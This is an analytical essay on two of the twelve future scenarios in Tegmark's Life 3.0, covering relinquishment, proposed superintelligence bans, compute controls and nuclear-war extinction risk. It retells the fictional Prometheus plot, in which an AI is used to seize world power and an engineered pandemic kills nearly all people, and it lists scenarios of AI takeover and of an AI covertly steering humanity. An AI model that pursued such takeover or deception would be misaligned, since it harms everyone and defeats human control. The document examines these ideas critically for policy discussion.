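# Reversion and Self-destruction: two futures without superintelligence in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

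## The twelve scenarios and the place of these two

Reversion and Self-destruction are two of the twelve possible futures in physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about artificial intelligence (AI). In Reversion, humanity returns to early medieval technology and forgets the rest. In Self-destruction, humanity dies out before anyone creates superintelligence, meaning general intelligence far beyond the human level. Both come at the end of the fifth chapter, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", which covers "aftermath scenarios", the long-run outcomes of the race towards advanced AI. They are among the four scenarios without a superintelligence. The other eight have one, and focus on how humans fare beside it or under it.

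### The book and its question

Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had spent most of his career on cosmology when he founded a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in the spring of 2014. His co-founders were his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Their premise was that technology gives life the power either to flourish as never before or to destroy itself. The roughly thirty people at the first meeting agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but that the first major goal should be to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. Tegmark names the same three dangers in his one-line summary of Self-destruction.

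In January 2015 FLI gathered leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico. More than eight thousand people signed an open letter that came out of the conference. Its gist was that the field's goal should change from intelligence to beneficial intelligence. Tegmark left convinced that the discussion was too important to leave to AI researchers, and he says this is why he wrote the book. The book is therefore partly a campaigning work. The physicist Brian Keating, reviewing it in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* (2018), complained that it had too many plugs for funding FLI.

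Tegmark raises the central question of the fifth chapter at the end of the fourth. When people ask him what will happen once machines match humans, he calls it a trick question. If a technologically superior alien civilisation arrived tomorrow, it would make sense to ask what will happen, because humans would probably have no say in it. But humans would shape a superior civilisation that they built themselves, so he wants people to ask what *should* happen, because people who don't know what they want are unlikely to get it. The Future of Life Institute's *superintelligence survey*, which is opt-in and linked to the book, repeats this contrast and then asks readers what sort of future they want.

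Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, whether good or bad. A chess program has narrow intelligence because it can accomplish only one kind of goal, while general intelligence can accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a human, and superintelligence to mean intelligence far beyond that level.

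The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. Designing AI is a cognitive task, so a machine that does it well can improve its own design, and the improved machine can do so again. If capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, it doubles at regular intervals, as a population or a nuclear chain reaction does. Tegmark calls this an intelligence explosion. He adds that it starts only once the machine's work costs less than that of human programmers. If the machine costs a million dollars for each hour of human-level work, humans can improve it more cheaply.

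The book opens with a short story about an intelligence explosion. A secretive group inside a technology company, the Omegas, builds an AI named Prometheus that is exceptionally good at programming other AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. It redesigns itself for the first time within an hour, and by nightfall its tenth version is ready to earn money doing online piecework. Over the following months and years, the Omegas use Prometheus to run a media empire, supply inventions to apparently unconnected companies, and groom candidates for election. They keep the main system off the internet so that it cannot escape. By the end, an alliance of companies under their control has taken over most of the work of national governments, and a single power runs the planet. Tegmark stops there and asks what the Omegas' plan was. Reversion is one possible answer, in which they use their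 power to abolish modern technology, including Prometheus.

### The list and its grouping

Before presenting the scenarios, Tegmark asks his readers seven questions. The first is whether they want superintelligence to exist. Others concern whether humans should survive in their present form, whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. He then summarises the twelve scenarios in a table. Conn (2017) reproduced it almost word for word in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, written for FLI's website.

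The table below condenses those descriptions and adds the grouping Tegmark gives at the end of the chapter. A cyborg is a hybrid of human and machine, and an upload is a human mind running as software.

| Scenario | What happens | Tegmark's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences | Coexistence, because the AI wants it |
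| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Coexistence, because the AI wants it |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace with a guaranteed income and no property | Prevention, because nobody has an incentive to build superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | One superintelligence interferes only as far as it must to stop anyone making another, and technology stalls for good | Prevention by an AI |
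| Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI works for human happiness from hiding, so that people feel in charge and many doubt it exists | Coexistence, because the AI wants it |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and draw technology and wealth from it, for good or ill | Coexistence, because humans force it |
| Conquerors | An AI takes over, decides that humans are dangerous, annoying or wasteful, and gets rid of them | Extinction, with AIs as successors |
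| Descendants | AIs replace humans gently, and people regard them as worthy children | Extinction, with AIs as successors |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like animals in a zoo | Coexistence, because the AI wants it |
| 1984 | A worldwide surveillance state under human control permanently bans some kinds of AI research | Prevention by humans |
| Reversion | Humanity goes back to a pre-technological life modelled on the Amish, a Christian farming people who shun much modern technology | Prevention by deliberate forgetting |
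| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself off by other means before it creates superintelligence | Extinction, with no successor |

Five scenarios thus end in coexistence, four in prevention and three in extinction. The grouping is rough. Gatekeeper counts as prevention, although it already has a superintelligence, which prevents the creation of a second one. Zookeeper is listed among the futures with "friendly" AI, even though its humans lament their fate.

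Reversion is also an awkward fit. In the table, Tegmark describes it as a halt to progress *towards* superintelligence. In the full story, the Omegas already have a superintelligence. They use it to take over the world and strip away its technology, and only then destroy the superintelligence and prevent its return. This matters to anyone who likes Reversion as a way to avoid the dangers of advanced AI, because in the full story humanity has to face those dangers first.

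Sorting the twelve scenarios by whether humans and a superintelligence exist in the long run is cleaner than using the chapter's own headings. Both exist in the five coexistence scenarios and in Gatekeeper. In Conquerors and Descendants, only the machines remain. Egalitarian utopia, 1984 and Reversion have humans but no superintelligence, though in Egalitarian utopia the humans live alongside cyborgs and uploads. Only Self-destruction has neither. It can be confused with Conquerors because humans are gone in both, but in Conquerors a superintelligence wipes them out. Self-destruction can still involve weapons that use much simpler AI.

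The order of the scenarios is also part of the argument. Reversion comes just after the surveillance state of 1984, and Tegmark introduces it as a tempting way to escape the perils of technology without settling for stagnant totalitarianism. Self-destruction follows a page later and counters the appeal of Reversion's quiet farming life. After spending most of the chapter on the problems that future technology might cause, Tegmark turns to the problems that a lack of it might cause, such as having no defence against an asteroid.

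### What kind of claim a scenario makes

Tegmark says he chose the twelve scenarios to cover the central hopes and fears in the literature, from high-tech futures to futures with no technology. He does not present them as forecasts, and he says that the list is incomplete and many entries are thin on detail. Because he chose the scenarios for their range, the fact that three of the twelve end in human extinction does not imply a one-in-four risk of extinction. He expects firmer conclusions from his next chapter, on the next billion years, because the laws of physics set the limits there, whereas the outcome over ten thousand years depends on what people and machines choose to do.

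Tegmark mostly wants the scenarios to provoke a reaction. He tried them on friends and colleagues and found no consensus. Even people who liked a particular scenario tended to find something in it that bothered them, and he concludes that all twelve contain objectionable elements. A scenario can serve this purpose without being probable, as long as it is clear enough to argue about and not obviously impossible.

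Still, each scenario contains claims about the world that can be right or wrong. Reversion's claims concern whether a society can lose its technology and how long the loss would last. Self-destruction's concern weapons, accidents and climate, and some include numbers. Self-destruction is also a broad category that covers any route to extinction other than superintelligence, while Reversion, as the main text tells it, is a single plot with named actors and a fixed sequence of events. A broad category is nearly always more likely than a detailed plot, so it would be a mistake to compare the two as rival predictions of the same kind.

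Reviewers paid more attention to the book's manner than to the separate scenarios. Keating found the case for caution persuasive and wrote that the opening story reads "as if it had been ripped from a screenplay". He does not discuss the twelve futures, but he begins with Einstein's quip that the Fourth World War will be fought with sticks and stones, and suggests that AI may be what reduces us to them. That ruined world differs from both Reversion, where people return to simple tools deliberately, and Self-destruction, where nobody survives.

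*Publishers Weekly* thought that Tegmark's call for research into controlling superintelligent machines was hard to reconcile with his admission that control would be almost impossible. The objection applies to Reversion, whose plot works only if the Omegas keep Prometheus obedient until it is destroyed. Frank Rose, in *The Wall Street Journal*, considered the invitation to readers to choose a future noble but naive. He has a point about these two scenarios, because knowing what most people want would not by itself prevent either one. In Reversion a handful of people choose for everybody else by deceit, and in Self-destruction the outcome happens even though virtually nobody wants it. Tegmark could fairly reply that people who have thought about such outcomes in advance are better placed to prevent them, but that reply depends on institutions that can act on what people want, and asking people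 what they want does not create those institutions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a more general objection in 2008, nine years before the book appeared, in a remark quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on Singularity* (2013). He saw no reason at all to believe in a coming singularity, or intelligence explosion. Being able to visualise a future, he said, is "not evidence that it is likely or even possible", and he gave domed cities as an example. His dismissal of the singularity has aged badly, given how far AI has come since 2008, but his point about visualising the future does not depend on it. That point applies especially to vivid stories, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told.

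Tegmark accepts a good part of this. He gives his own examples of unfulfilled technological promises, including fusion power plants and flying cars. But he also lists confident denials that proved wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1956 the British Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called talk of space travel "utter bilge". Tegmark argues from physics that superintelligence is possible, since a brain is an arrangement of ordinary particles that computes, and no known law forbids an arrangement that computes better. This answers Pinker on whether superintelligence is possible, but leaves open how likely it is.

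Neither side of that exchange settles much about Reversion or Self-destruction, because the two scenarios depend on different kinds of evidence. At least one danger in Self-destruction is real, since nuclear weapons already exist, and the dispute is over how often a nuclear war might start and whether it could kill everyone. Reversion requires a superintelligence, a group able to control it, and a decision by that group to discard it. Pinker's warning applies far more strongly to that chain of events than to the general idea that a civilisation might lose its knowledge.

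## Reversion: erasing modern technology

Reversion addresses a problem with relinquishment that Tegmark raises in the preceding scenario, called 1984. Relinquishment means deliberately giving up a technology, or technology in general, to avoid its dangers. Tegmark thinks broad relinquishment is viable only if a global totalitarian state enforces it, and he notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler came to the same conclusion. He reasons that if some nations or groups give up a transformative technology while others keep it, those that keep it will gradually gain enough wealth and power to take over.

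Tegmark's example is the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but had not developed firearms as aggressively as the Europeans, and Britain defeated them. China had worse guns but had never renounced them, so the war is better evidence about falling behind than about giving up technology. The argument still holds, though, because a country that lags by choice is just as exposed as one that lags by neglect.

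Totalitarian states have generally collapsed in the past, but Tegmark thinks surveillance technology could make a new one last. He quotes a former officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, who regretted that he could tap only forty phones at a time. The world state in Tegmark's 1984 scenario can record every call and card payment, and it uses AI far below human level to pick out potential troublemakers. It survives for many millennia and deletes the idea of superintelligence from official records.

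Reversion offers the same protection without the permanent policing that a ban requires, because people who have never heard of computers won't build them.

### The plot

The story starts after the Omegas have used Prometheus to take over the world. A global propaganda campaign romanticises the simple farming life of 1,500 years ago. Then an engineered pandemic, which the planners blame on terrorists, cuts the world's population to about 100 million. The planners secretly target the pandemic so that nobody who knows anything about science or technology survives.

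Robots controlled by Prometheus empty and raze the cities, on the pretext that crowds spread infection. The survivors receive large tracts of vacant land and learn to farm, fish and hunt using only early medieval technology. Meanwhile, armies of robots remove factories, power lines, paved roads and every other trace of modern technology, and stop anyone from documenting or recreating it. Once people everywhere have forgotten this technology, the robots dismantle one another until almost none remain. A large thermonuclear explosion then vaporises the last robots and Prometheus itself.

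Tegmark gives the number of survivors but not the number of dead. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so the plan kills roughly 7.4 billion, or nearly 99% of humanity. The one-line summary in his table leaves this out. Tegmark raises no moral objection when he tells the story. He objects that Reversion cannot last.

Tegmark also says little about how people would forget modern technology. The youngest survivors would remember phones and aircraft all their lives and tell their children about them, so the robots would have to stand guard for at least one human lifetime, and probably several. During that time, a robot controlled by a superintelligence would stop anyone who tried to sketch an engine. Tegmark presents Reversion as an escape from totalitarianism, but its people would first have to live under a stricter form of it than the citizens of 1984 do.

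### Would the technology stay lost?

Tegmark writes that the plan would give humanity "over a millennium of additional time" without worries about AI or totalitarianism. His one historical precedent is that people largely forgot some widely used Roman technologies for about a thousand years, until the Renaissance. He also cites Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which illustrate the idea but, as fiction, cannot support the millennium figure. In the novels, a secret plan shortens a dark age from 30,000 years to 1,000. Tegmark suggests that clever planners might do the opposite and prolong a reversion by erasing even the knowledge of agriculture.

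The fall of Rome is only a partial precedent for reversion, which leaves no manuscripts and no neighbours who kept the lost knowledge. Rome's losses were heaviest in the west of the empire. The eastern half lasted until 1453, and scholars there and in the Islamic world preserved and extended ancient learning, so western Europeans could recover much of it. Meanwhile, western Europeans were also inventing new things, such as mechanical clocks and spectacles.

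*The Cultural Niche* (2011), by the anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, describes a much smaller case that is closer to Tegmark's plot. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. The survivors could not make kayaks or bows and arrows until about 1862, when Inuit from the Baffin Island region arrived and taught them how. So a disease can wipe out a technology by killing the people who know how to make it, even if the survivors remember the technology and badly need it. But that group was tiny, and Henrich argues in other work that large, well-connected populations are better at keeping and improving their skills. A hundred million farmers would have far more chances to rediscover lost skills.

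The philosopher William MacAskill asks almost the same question as Tegmark in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he considers whether civilisation would recover from a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity. He thinks it probably would, because survivors would still have domesticated crops, tools, buildings, libraries and many practical skills. One of his main worries is that a second industrial revolution might need easily accessible coal, much of which earlier generations have already burned. His optimism does not directly apply to Reversion, because he has accidents and wars in mind, while in Tegmark's story somebody sets out to destroy the things that would make recovery possible. Of the advantages MacAskill lists, the survivors in Reversion keep little more than their crops and animals.

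The figure of "over a millennium" is roughly what we would expect if history repeated itself at its original speed. Tegmark sends his survivors back to the technology of about the year 500, and it took nearly 1,300 years to get from there to the Industrial Revolution.

Redeveloping modern technology could be faster or slower than it was the first time. The survivors would have better crop varieties than medieval farmers had, and perhaps some ideas that the robots missed, such as that invisible organisms cause disease. But there would be fewer of them than the roughly 200 million people alive in the year 500. With plenty of land, their population might grow by 0.5% a year and reach the 1750 level of about 800 million in some four centuries. At 0.1% a year, which is nearer to the long-run average before modern times, it would take two thousand years. Industrialisation may also have depended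 on luck, since it began only once, whereas farming arose independently in several parts of the world. Tegmark's guess of a millennium is reasonable, but several centuries or several millennia are equally defensible.

Even if we accept the figure, reversion postpones the choice about superintelligence for perhaps a tenth of the chapter's 10,000-year timescale. Humanity would then face that choice again, with no memory of the earlier debate. Tegmark concedes that people would probably either return to high technology or die out eventually.

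### Who would carry out such a plan?

Tegmark never explains who decides on Reversion or why. He also does not say what happens to the Omegas, who know more about building AI than anyone else, though presumably they die or keep quiet.

Their motive is puzzling, because people who could keep Prometheus obedient through decades of such work would seem to have solved the problem that makes superintelligence frightening. They could use it to cure diseases. If they feared rival machines, they could use it to prevent those without killing anyone, as in the Gatekeeper scenario.

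Tegmark gives a possible motive for Reversion in his discussion of the Enslaved god scenario. Even if humans keep a superintelligence confined, he writes, the noble goals of its controllers may turn into horrible ones within a few generations. Most organisations fall apart after years or decades, and the Catholic Church is his only example of one that has lasted two millennia. The Omegas might therefore trust themselves, but not their successors, with Prometheus. If they destroyed only Prometheus, somebody else could build another. A permanent gatekeeper could prevent that, but it would have to be trusted forever, whereas Reversion requires trusting Prometheus only until it has erased modern technology.

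That makes the plan understandable, though hardly appealing. The Omegas would kill nearly everyone alive to protect later generations from misrule, and by Tegmark's account that protection would eventually end.

### The Amish comparison

Tegmark says the Amish inspired the scenario, but their approach to technology is quite different. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes communities that judge technologies by their likely effect on family and church life. Many Amish will not own a car but will accept a ride in one. They may refuse electricity from the public grid but run workshop tools on compressed air, or keep a telephone in a shed outside the house. The rules vary by district and change over time.

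These communities also live inside an industrial society, where they sell their products, buy manufactured goods and use hospitals. People who grow up Amish choose as adults whether to be baptized into the church, and some decide against it. The farmers in Reversion have no such choice, and they have no hospital to go to when they fall ill.

The comparison with the Amish also bears on Tegmark's economic argument. The Amish have given up several powerful technologies that their neighbours kept, yet they have not been taken over, and their numbers have grown quickly. This is possible because a state that has not given up modern technology protects them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court even excused their children from compulsory schooling after the eighth grade. Giving up some technologies can evidently work for a small group under such protection, but a nation that tried it among hostile rivals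 would have nobody to protect it.

### Narrower kinds of relinquishment

Few people who argue for relinquishment want anything like Reversion. The best-known plea came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, spreading the harm from a single mistake or malicious act. He proposed to restrict the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His models were the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. He admitted that verifying compliance would be hard and would conflict with privacy and commercial secrecy. Kurzweil rejects broad relinquishment but accepts what he calls fine-grained relinquishment,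 which means giving up particular dangerous applications while work in the wider field continues.

Tegmark now backs a narrow relinquishment. The Future of Life Institute, of which he is president, organised a statement whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the launch on 22 October 2025, though the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated five months later, 27 March 2026. By mid-2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures.

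The signatories' proposal leaves farming, medicine, almost all computing and most existing AI alone. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, told Hardin that it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Some politicians want to go further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. According to the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building it. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence the same month, although Out-Law News pointed out that private members' bills very rarely become law.

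### Does the 2017 argument count against the prohibition?

Tegmark's objection to broad relinquishment also appears to apply to a narrower ban on superintelligence. The world state in his 1984 scenario bans only certain kinds of AI research, and his economic argument applies to any single technology that enriches whoever keeps it. If superintelligence would make its owner powerful, a country that honoured the ban could end up like China in 1839.

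Tegmark answers that nobody would own it. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his essay against a Western race with China to build AGI, distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. If so, a country that broke the ban would gain nothing, and each government would have a selfish reason to impose one at home, much as governments already regulate drugs and aircraft. Meanwhile, they could all go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Once the United States and China have both adopted such standards, he expects them to strong-arm the rest of the world into following.

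He repeated the point in late 2025, in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution released the recording as *Superintelligence*. Tegmark said there were two races with China, one for dominance through controllable tools and one to release an uncontrollable superintelligence first. He was confident that the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. Part of his evidence was a story Elon Musk had told him about a 2023 meeting with Chinese officials, which is weak support for a forecast.

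This reply keeps the logic of the 2017 argument but no longer assumes that those who keep the technology benefit from it. That is plausible while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. But governments also have to believe that they would not benefit, and one overconfident government would be enough to restart the race. Anthony Aguirre, Tegmark's co-founder at the institute, accepts this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), writing that as long as one participant is committed to racing, the others feel they cannot stop. He sees a way out if they all recognise that the race is suicidal, as Washington and Moscow did when they learned that even an unanswered nuclear attack could ruin the attacker through nuclear winter, a long global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because both governments could study the same climate models, whereas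 a government that privately believed it had solved the control problem would have a strong reason to go first.

Ball's objections in the debate were more practical. He doubted that a law could define superintelligence without also forbidding systems that people would want, such as one that had largely solved mathematics and was speeding up science. Somebody would still have to do safety research, and he expected a ban to leave that to a specially approved group, perhaps "a global governmental cartel of some kind". This is close to Tegmark's own fear in his *1984* scenario. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to convince independent experts that a powerful system would stay under control, just as drug makers must show regulators that a medicine is safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December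 2026, describes a similar US law, with independent testing before release and an outright ban on the most dangerous systems. This approach avoids the problem of definition but does nothing about other countries.

For those, the institute's side relies mainly on hardware. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Chapter 8* of the same essay that the only known way to make powerful general AI requires enormous computations on specialised chips. Software crosses borders easily, but the chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, rather like enriched uranium. Manufacturers could also build in controls that make a chip report its location or stop working unless someone renews its licence. He thinks this requires no world government, because sovereign states could enforce agreed rules themselves, as they do under many treaties.

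Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose such a treaty, led by the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses a version in which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and verify one another's compliance. People could go on using existing AI systems. These measures would be more intrusive than drug regulation, but far from the total surveillance of *1984*. States would also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient, and Barnett suggests keeping track of the relevant researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

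Those research limits matter because chip controls weaken with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only one in about eight years at the slow rate, or in a little over two years at the fast rate. Once a consumer graphics card was enough, governments would have to watch everyone who owned one to enforce the prohibition, and Tegmark's 2017 claim would be much harder to answer. Barnett therefore urges governments to prepare now, while a handful of factories still make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips.

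## Self-destruction: extinction before superintelligence

In the Self-destruction scenario, Tegmark writes, "superintelligence is never created because humanity eliminates itself by other means", unlike in Conquerors, where a superintelligence kills humanity. He also warns that people who control a superintelligence could destroy themselves if their wisdom lags behind the technology it gives them. He calls that self-destruction too, but it falls outside this scenario because the superintelligence already exists.

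The definition also excludes most catastrophes. If a war killed nine people in ten, the survivors might rebuild and create superintelligence a few centuries later.

### Waiting for nature

In Tegmark's first extinction scenario, people "just wait" while their technology stops advancing, and nature kills them long before a billion years have passed. Asteroids and volcanoes are the nearer threats, and in about a billion years the warming Sun will boil away the oceans. Calling this self-destruction is a stretch, but Tegmark includes it because better technology could prevent it.

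How long people could safely wait for superintelligence depends partly on the natural risk of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates a ceiling on that risk from the time humans have already survived. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, it would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes a lower risk likely but not certain. This likely ceiling falls to 1 in 870,000 if we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago.

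The same formula turns these yearly ceilings into ceilings for longer periods:

| Ceiling on yearly natural risk | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 (almost certainly too high) | 7% | 51% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 87,000 (probably too high) | 1.1% | 11% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 870,000 (probably too high, from the whole genus) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 68% |

Our long history might just be luck, since only a species that survived can look back on its own survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models. If extinction rates were high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so early, and would look back on a short history. Our long history is therefore still good evidence that the extinction rate is low, unless science necessarily takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, which they find implausible.

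Fossils are a better guide to much longer periods than these ceilings are. The same paper counts 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. At that rate, a billion years would probably bring more than thirty, so Tegmark is right about the very long run.

But the fifth chapter covers 10,000 years, and nature is a minor threat over that period. This also weakens one of Tegmark's objections to Reversion, that people without modern technology would be "a defenseless sitting duck" for the next asteroid. In a thousand years of medieval farming, the risk of extinction from natural causes would probably be below about 1%. By one estimate, a very large volcanic eruption happens about every 17,000 years. Such an eruption might well cause famine, but people with stone tools survived the most severe one of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

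Asteroid defence has also advanced a little since Tegmark wrote that humanity had yet to develop any. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and measurably changed its orbit. An asteroid large enough to threaten extinction would be several kilometres wide and far harder to move.

### Accidental nuclear war

The second route could be much faster. Tegmark asks why humanity would commit omnicide, the killing of all humans by humans, when virtually nobody wants it. He answers that history is full of wars and accidents that essentially nobody wanted, and that game theory explains how sensible individual choices can add up to disaster. For example, a government that fears losing its nuclear missiles in a surprise attack has reason to keep them ready to launch within minutes, and so does its rival. Each is trying to protect itself, but together they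 leave very little time to discover that a warning is false.

Nuclear war has nearly started several times. Tegmark lists close calls caused by computer faults, a power failure, a navigation error and a bomber crash, among other things. He credits two Soviet officers in particular with helping to avert war. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov refused to consent to firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

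Given this record, Tegmark thinks the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war is very unlikely to be as low as 1 in 1,000 if present behaviour continues. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through a year without such a war is 0.999, and the chance of at least one war in 10,000 years is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the yearly risk and the length of time:

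| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Within 50 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Two nuclear-armed powers have coexisted since 1949 without a nuclear war. If we apply the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural extinction, those 77 years make a yearly risk above about 3% unlikely, but we can't tell from them whether the risk is 1% or a thousand times smaller. Near misses provide some more evidence, but we would have to guess how likely each was to end in war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food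 supplies, cites two quantitative models that give about 1% a year for full-scale nuclear war. Tegmark's 1 in 1,000 is therefore not alarmist, though it is still a judgement.

His calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Temporary jumps in risk during a crisis matter little, because the long-run average gives nearly the same answer. A permanent change matters far more. If governments abolished nuclear weapons after 200 years at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the total chance of war would be 18%. Arsenals have already shrunk a great deal since the 1980s, and ten thousand years is more than a hundred times as long as the nuclear age so far.

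Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the long-term chance of war. Suppose we think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and that it stays constant. The chance of war within 10,000 years is then the average of 99.995% and 10%, or about 55%. Averaging the two yearly risks first and then doing Tegmark's calculation would give 99%.

Using 10,000 years is also a problem for this scenario because self-destruction has to happen before superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence takes fifty years, only the first column of the table applies, and a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 gives a 5% chance of war before then. The 10,000-year calculation is alarming for a world that never builds superintelligence, such as the one in *1984*, but much less so for a world that builds it soon.

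### Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

Tegmark distinguishes nuclear war from extinction. He writes that a global war might kill 90% of humanity, but that most scientists guess it would leave some people alive. According to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, the last few per cent are hard to kill because a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it in time.

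Nuclear winter is the main danger to people who live far from any target. Burning cities can send smoke into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where no rain falls to wash it out. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that the smoke therefore stays up for years, spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight.

Tegmark reprints a map from Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, showing the cooling after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. In the first two summers, temperatures fall by about 20°C in much of the main farmland of the United States, Europe, Russia and China, and by 35°C in parts of Russia. About half of that cooling remains a decade later. In a later simulation, which Eos covered, the global average temperature falls by nearly 10°C after two or three years, and the sunlight reaching the ground drops by about 75%. The two results are compatible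 because the oceans cool much less than the middle of a continent.

In 2022 Robock and his colleagues estimated how many people would starve. In their largest modelled war, 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Food energy from the main crops falls by around 90% in the third and fourth years. If countries stop trading food, more than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. Roughly a billion people still survive. Australia does best, because its wheat still grows well in the cooler weather.

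Other scientists doubt that so much soot would get so high. Tegmark says in a footnote that when people tell him nuclear winter has been debunked, he asks for a peer-reviewed paper, and that there seem to be none. A partial answer came the year after his book, when Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty small weapons. Earlier studies had assumed that such a war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Starting from the same assumption, the group at Los Alamos National Laboratory got a similar change in climate. But when they simulated the fires themselves, they got 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of it too low to escape the weather, and none of these simulations produced a nuclear winter.

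So the two sides disagree mainly about fires. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a third study of the same war, suggests that the weapons would cool the globe by 1 to 1.5°C if they set dense city centres alight, but little or not at all if they burned suburbs, according to a 2020 ZME Science report.

None of this disproves Tegmark's figures, which are for a far larger war. Jon Reisner himself told Eos that the effect of a nuclear exchange on the climate was still unresolved. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress commissioned, similarly found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the food supply, and that the fires and the human response are among the least understood parts. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It also found that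 many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist today. Its own large scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Robock's. The committee wants research groups to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results.

The dispute over soot has limited bearing on extinction, because about a billion people survive even if Robock's group is right, and more survive if Reisner's is.

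Tegmark also argues that the worst effects may be ones nobody has thought of. Governments built their arsenals before they understood fallout. Later they learned that a single hydrogen bomb exploded high above the Earth could disable electrical equipment over a vast area, including the pumps that supply cities with water. Scientists recognised nuclear winter only after four decades. He concludes that the chance of a nuclear war causing extinction isn't large, but nobody can confidently call it zero.

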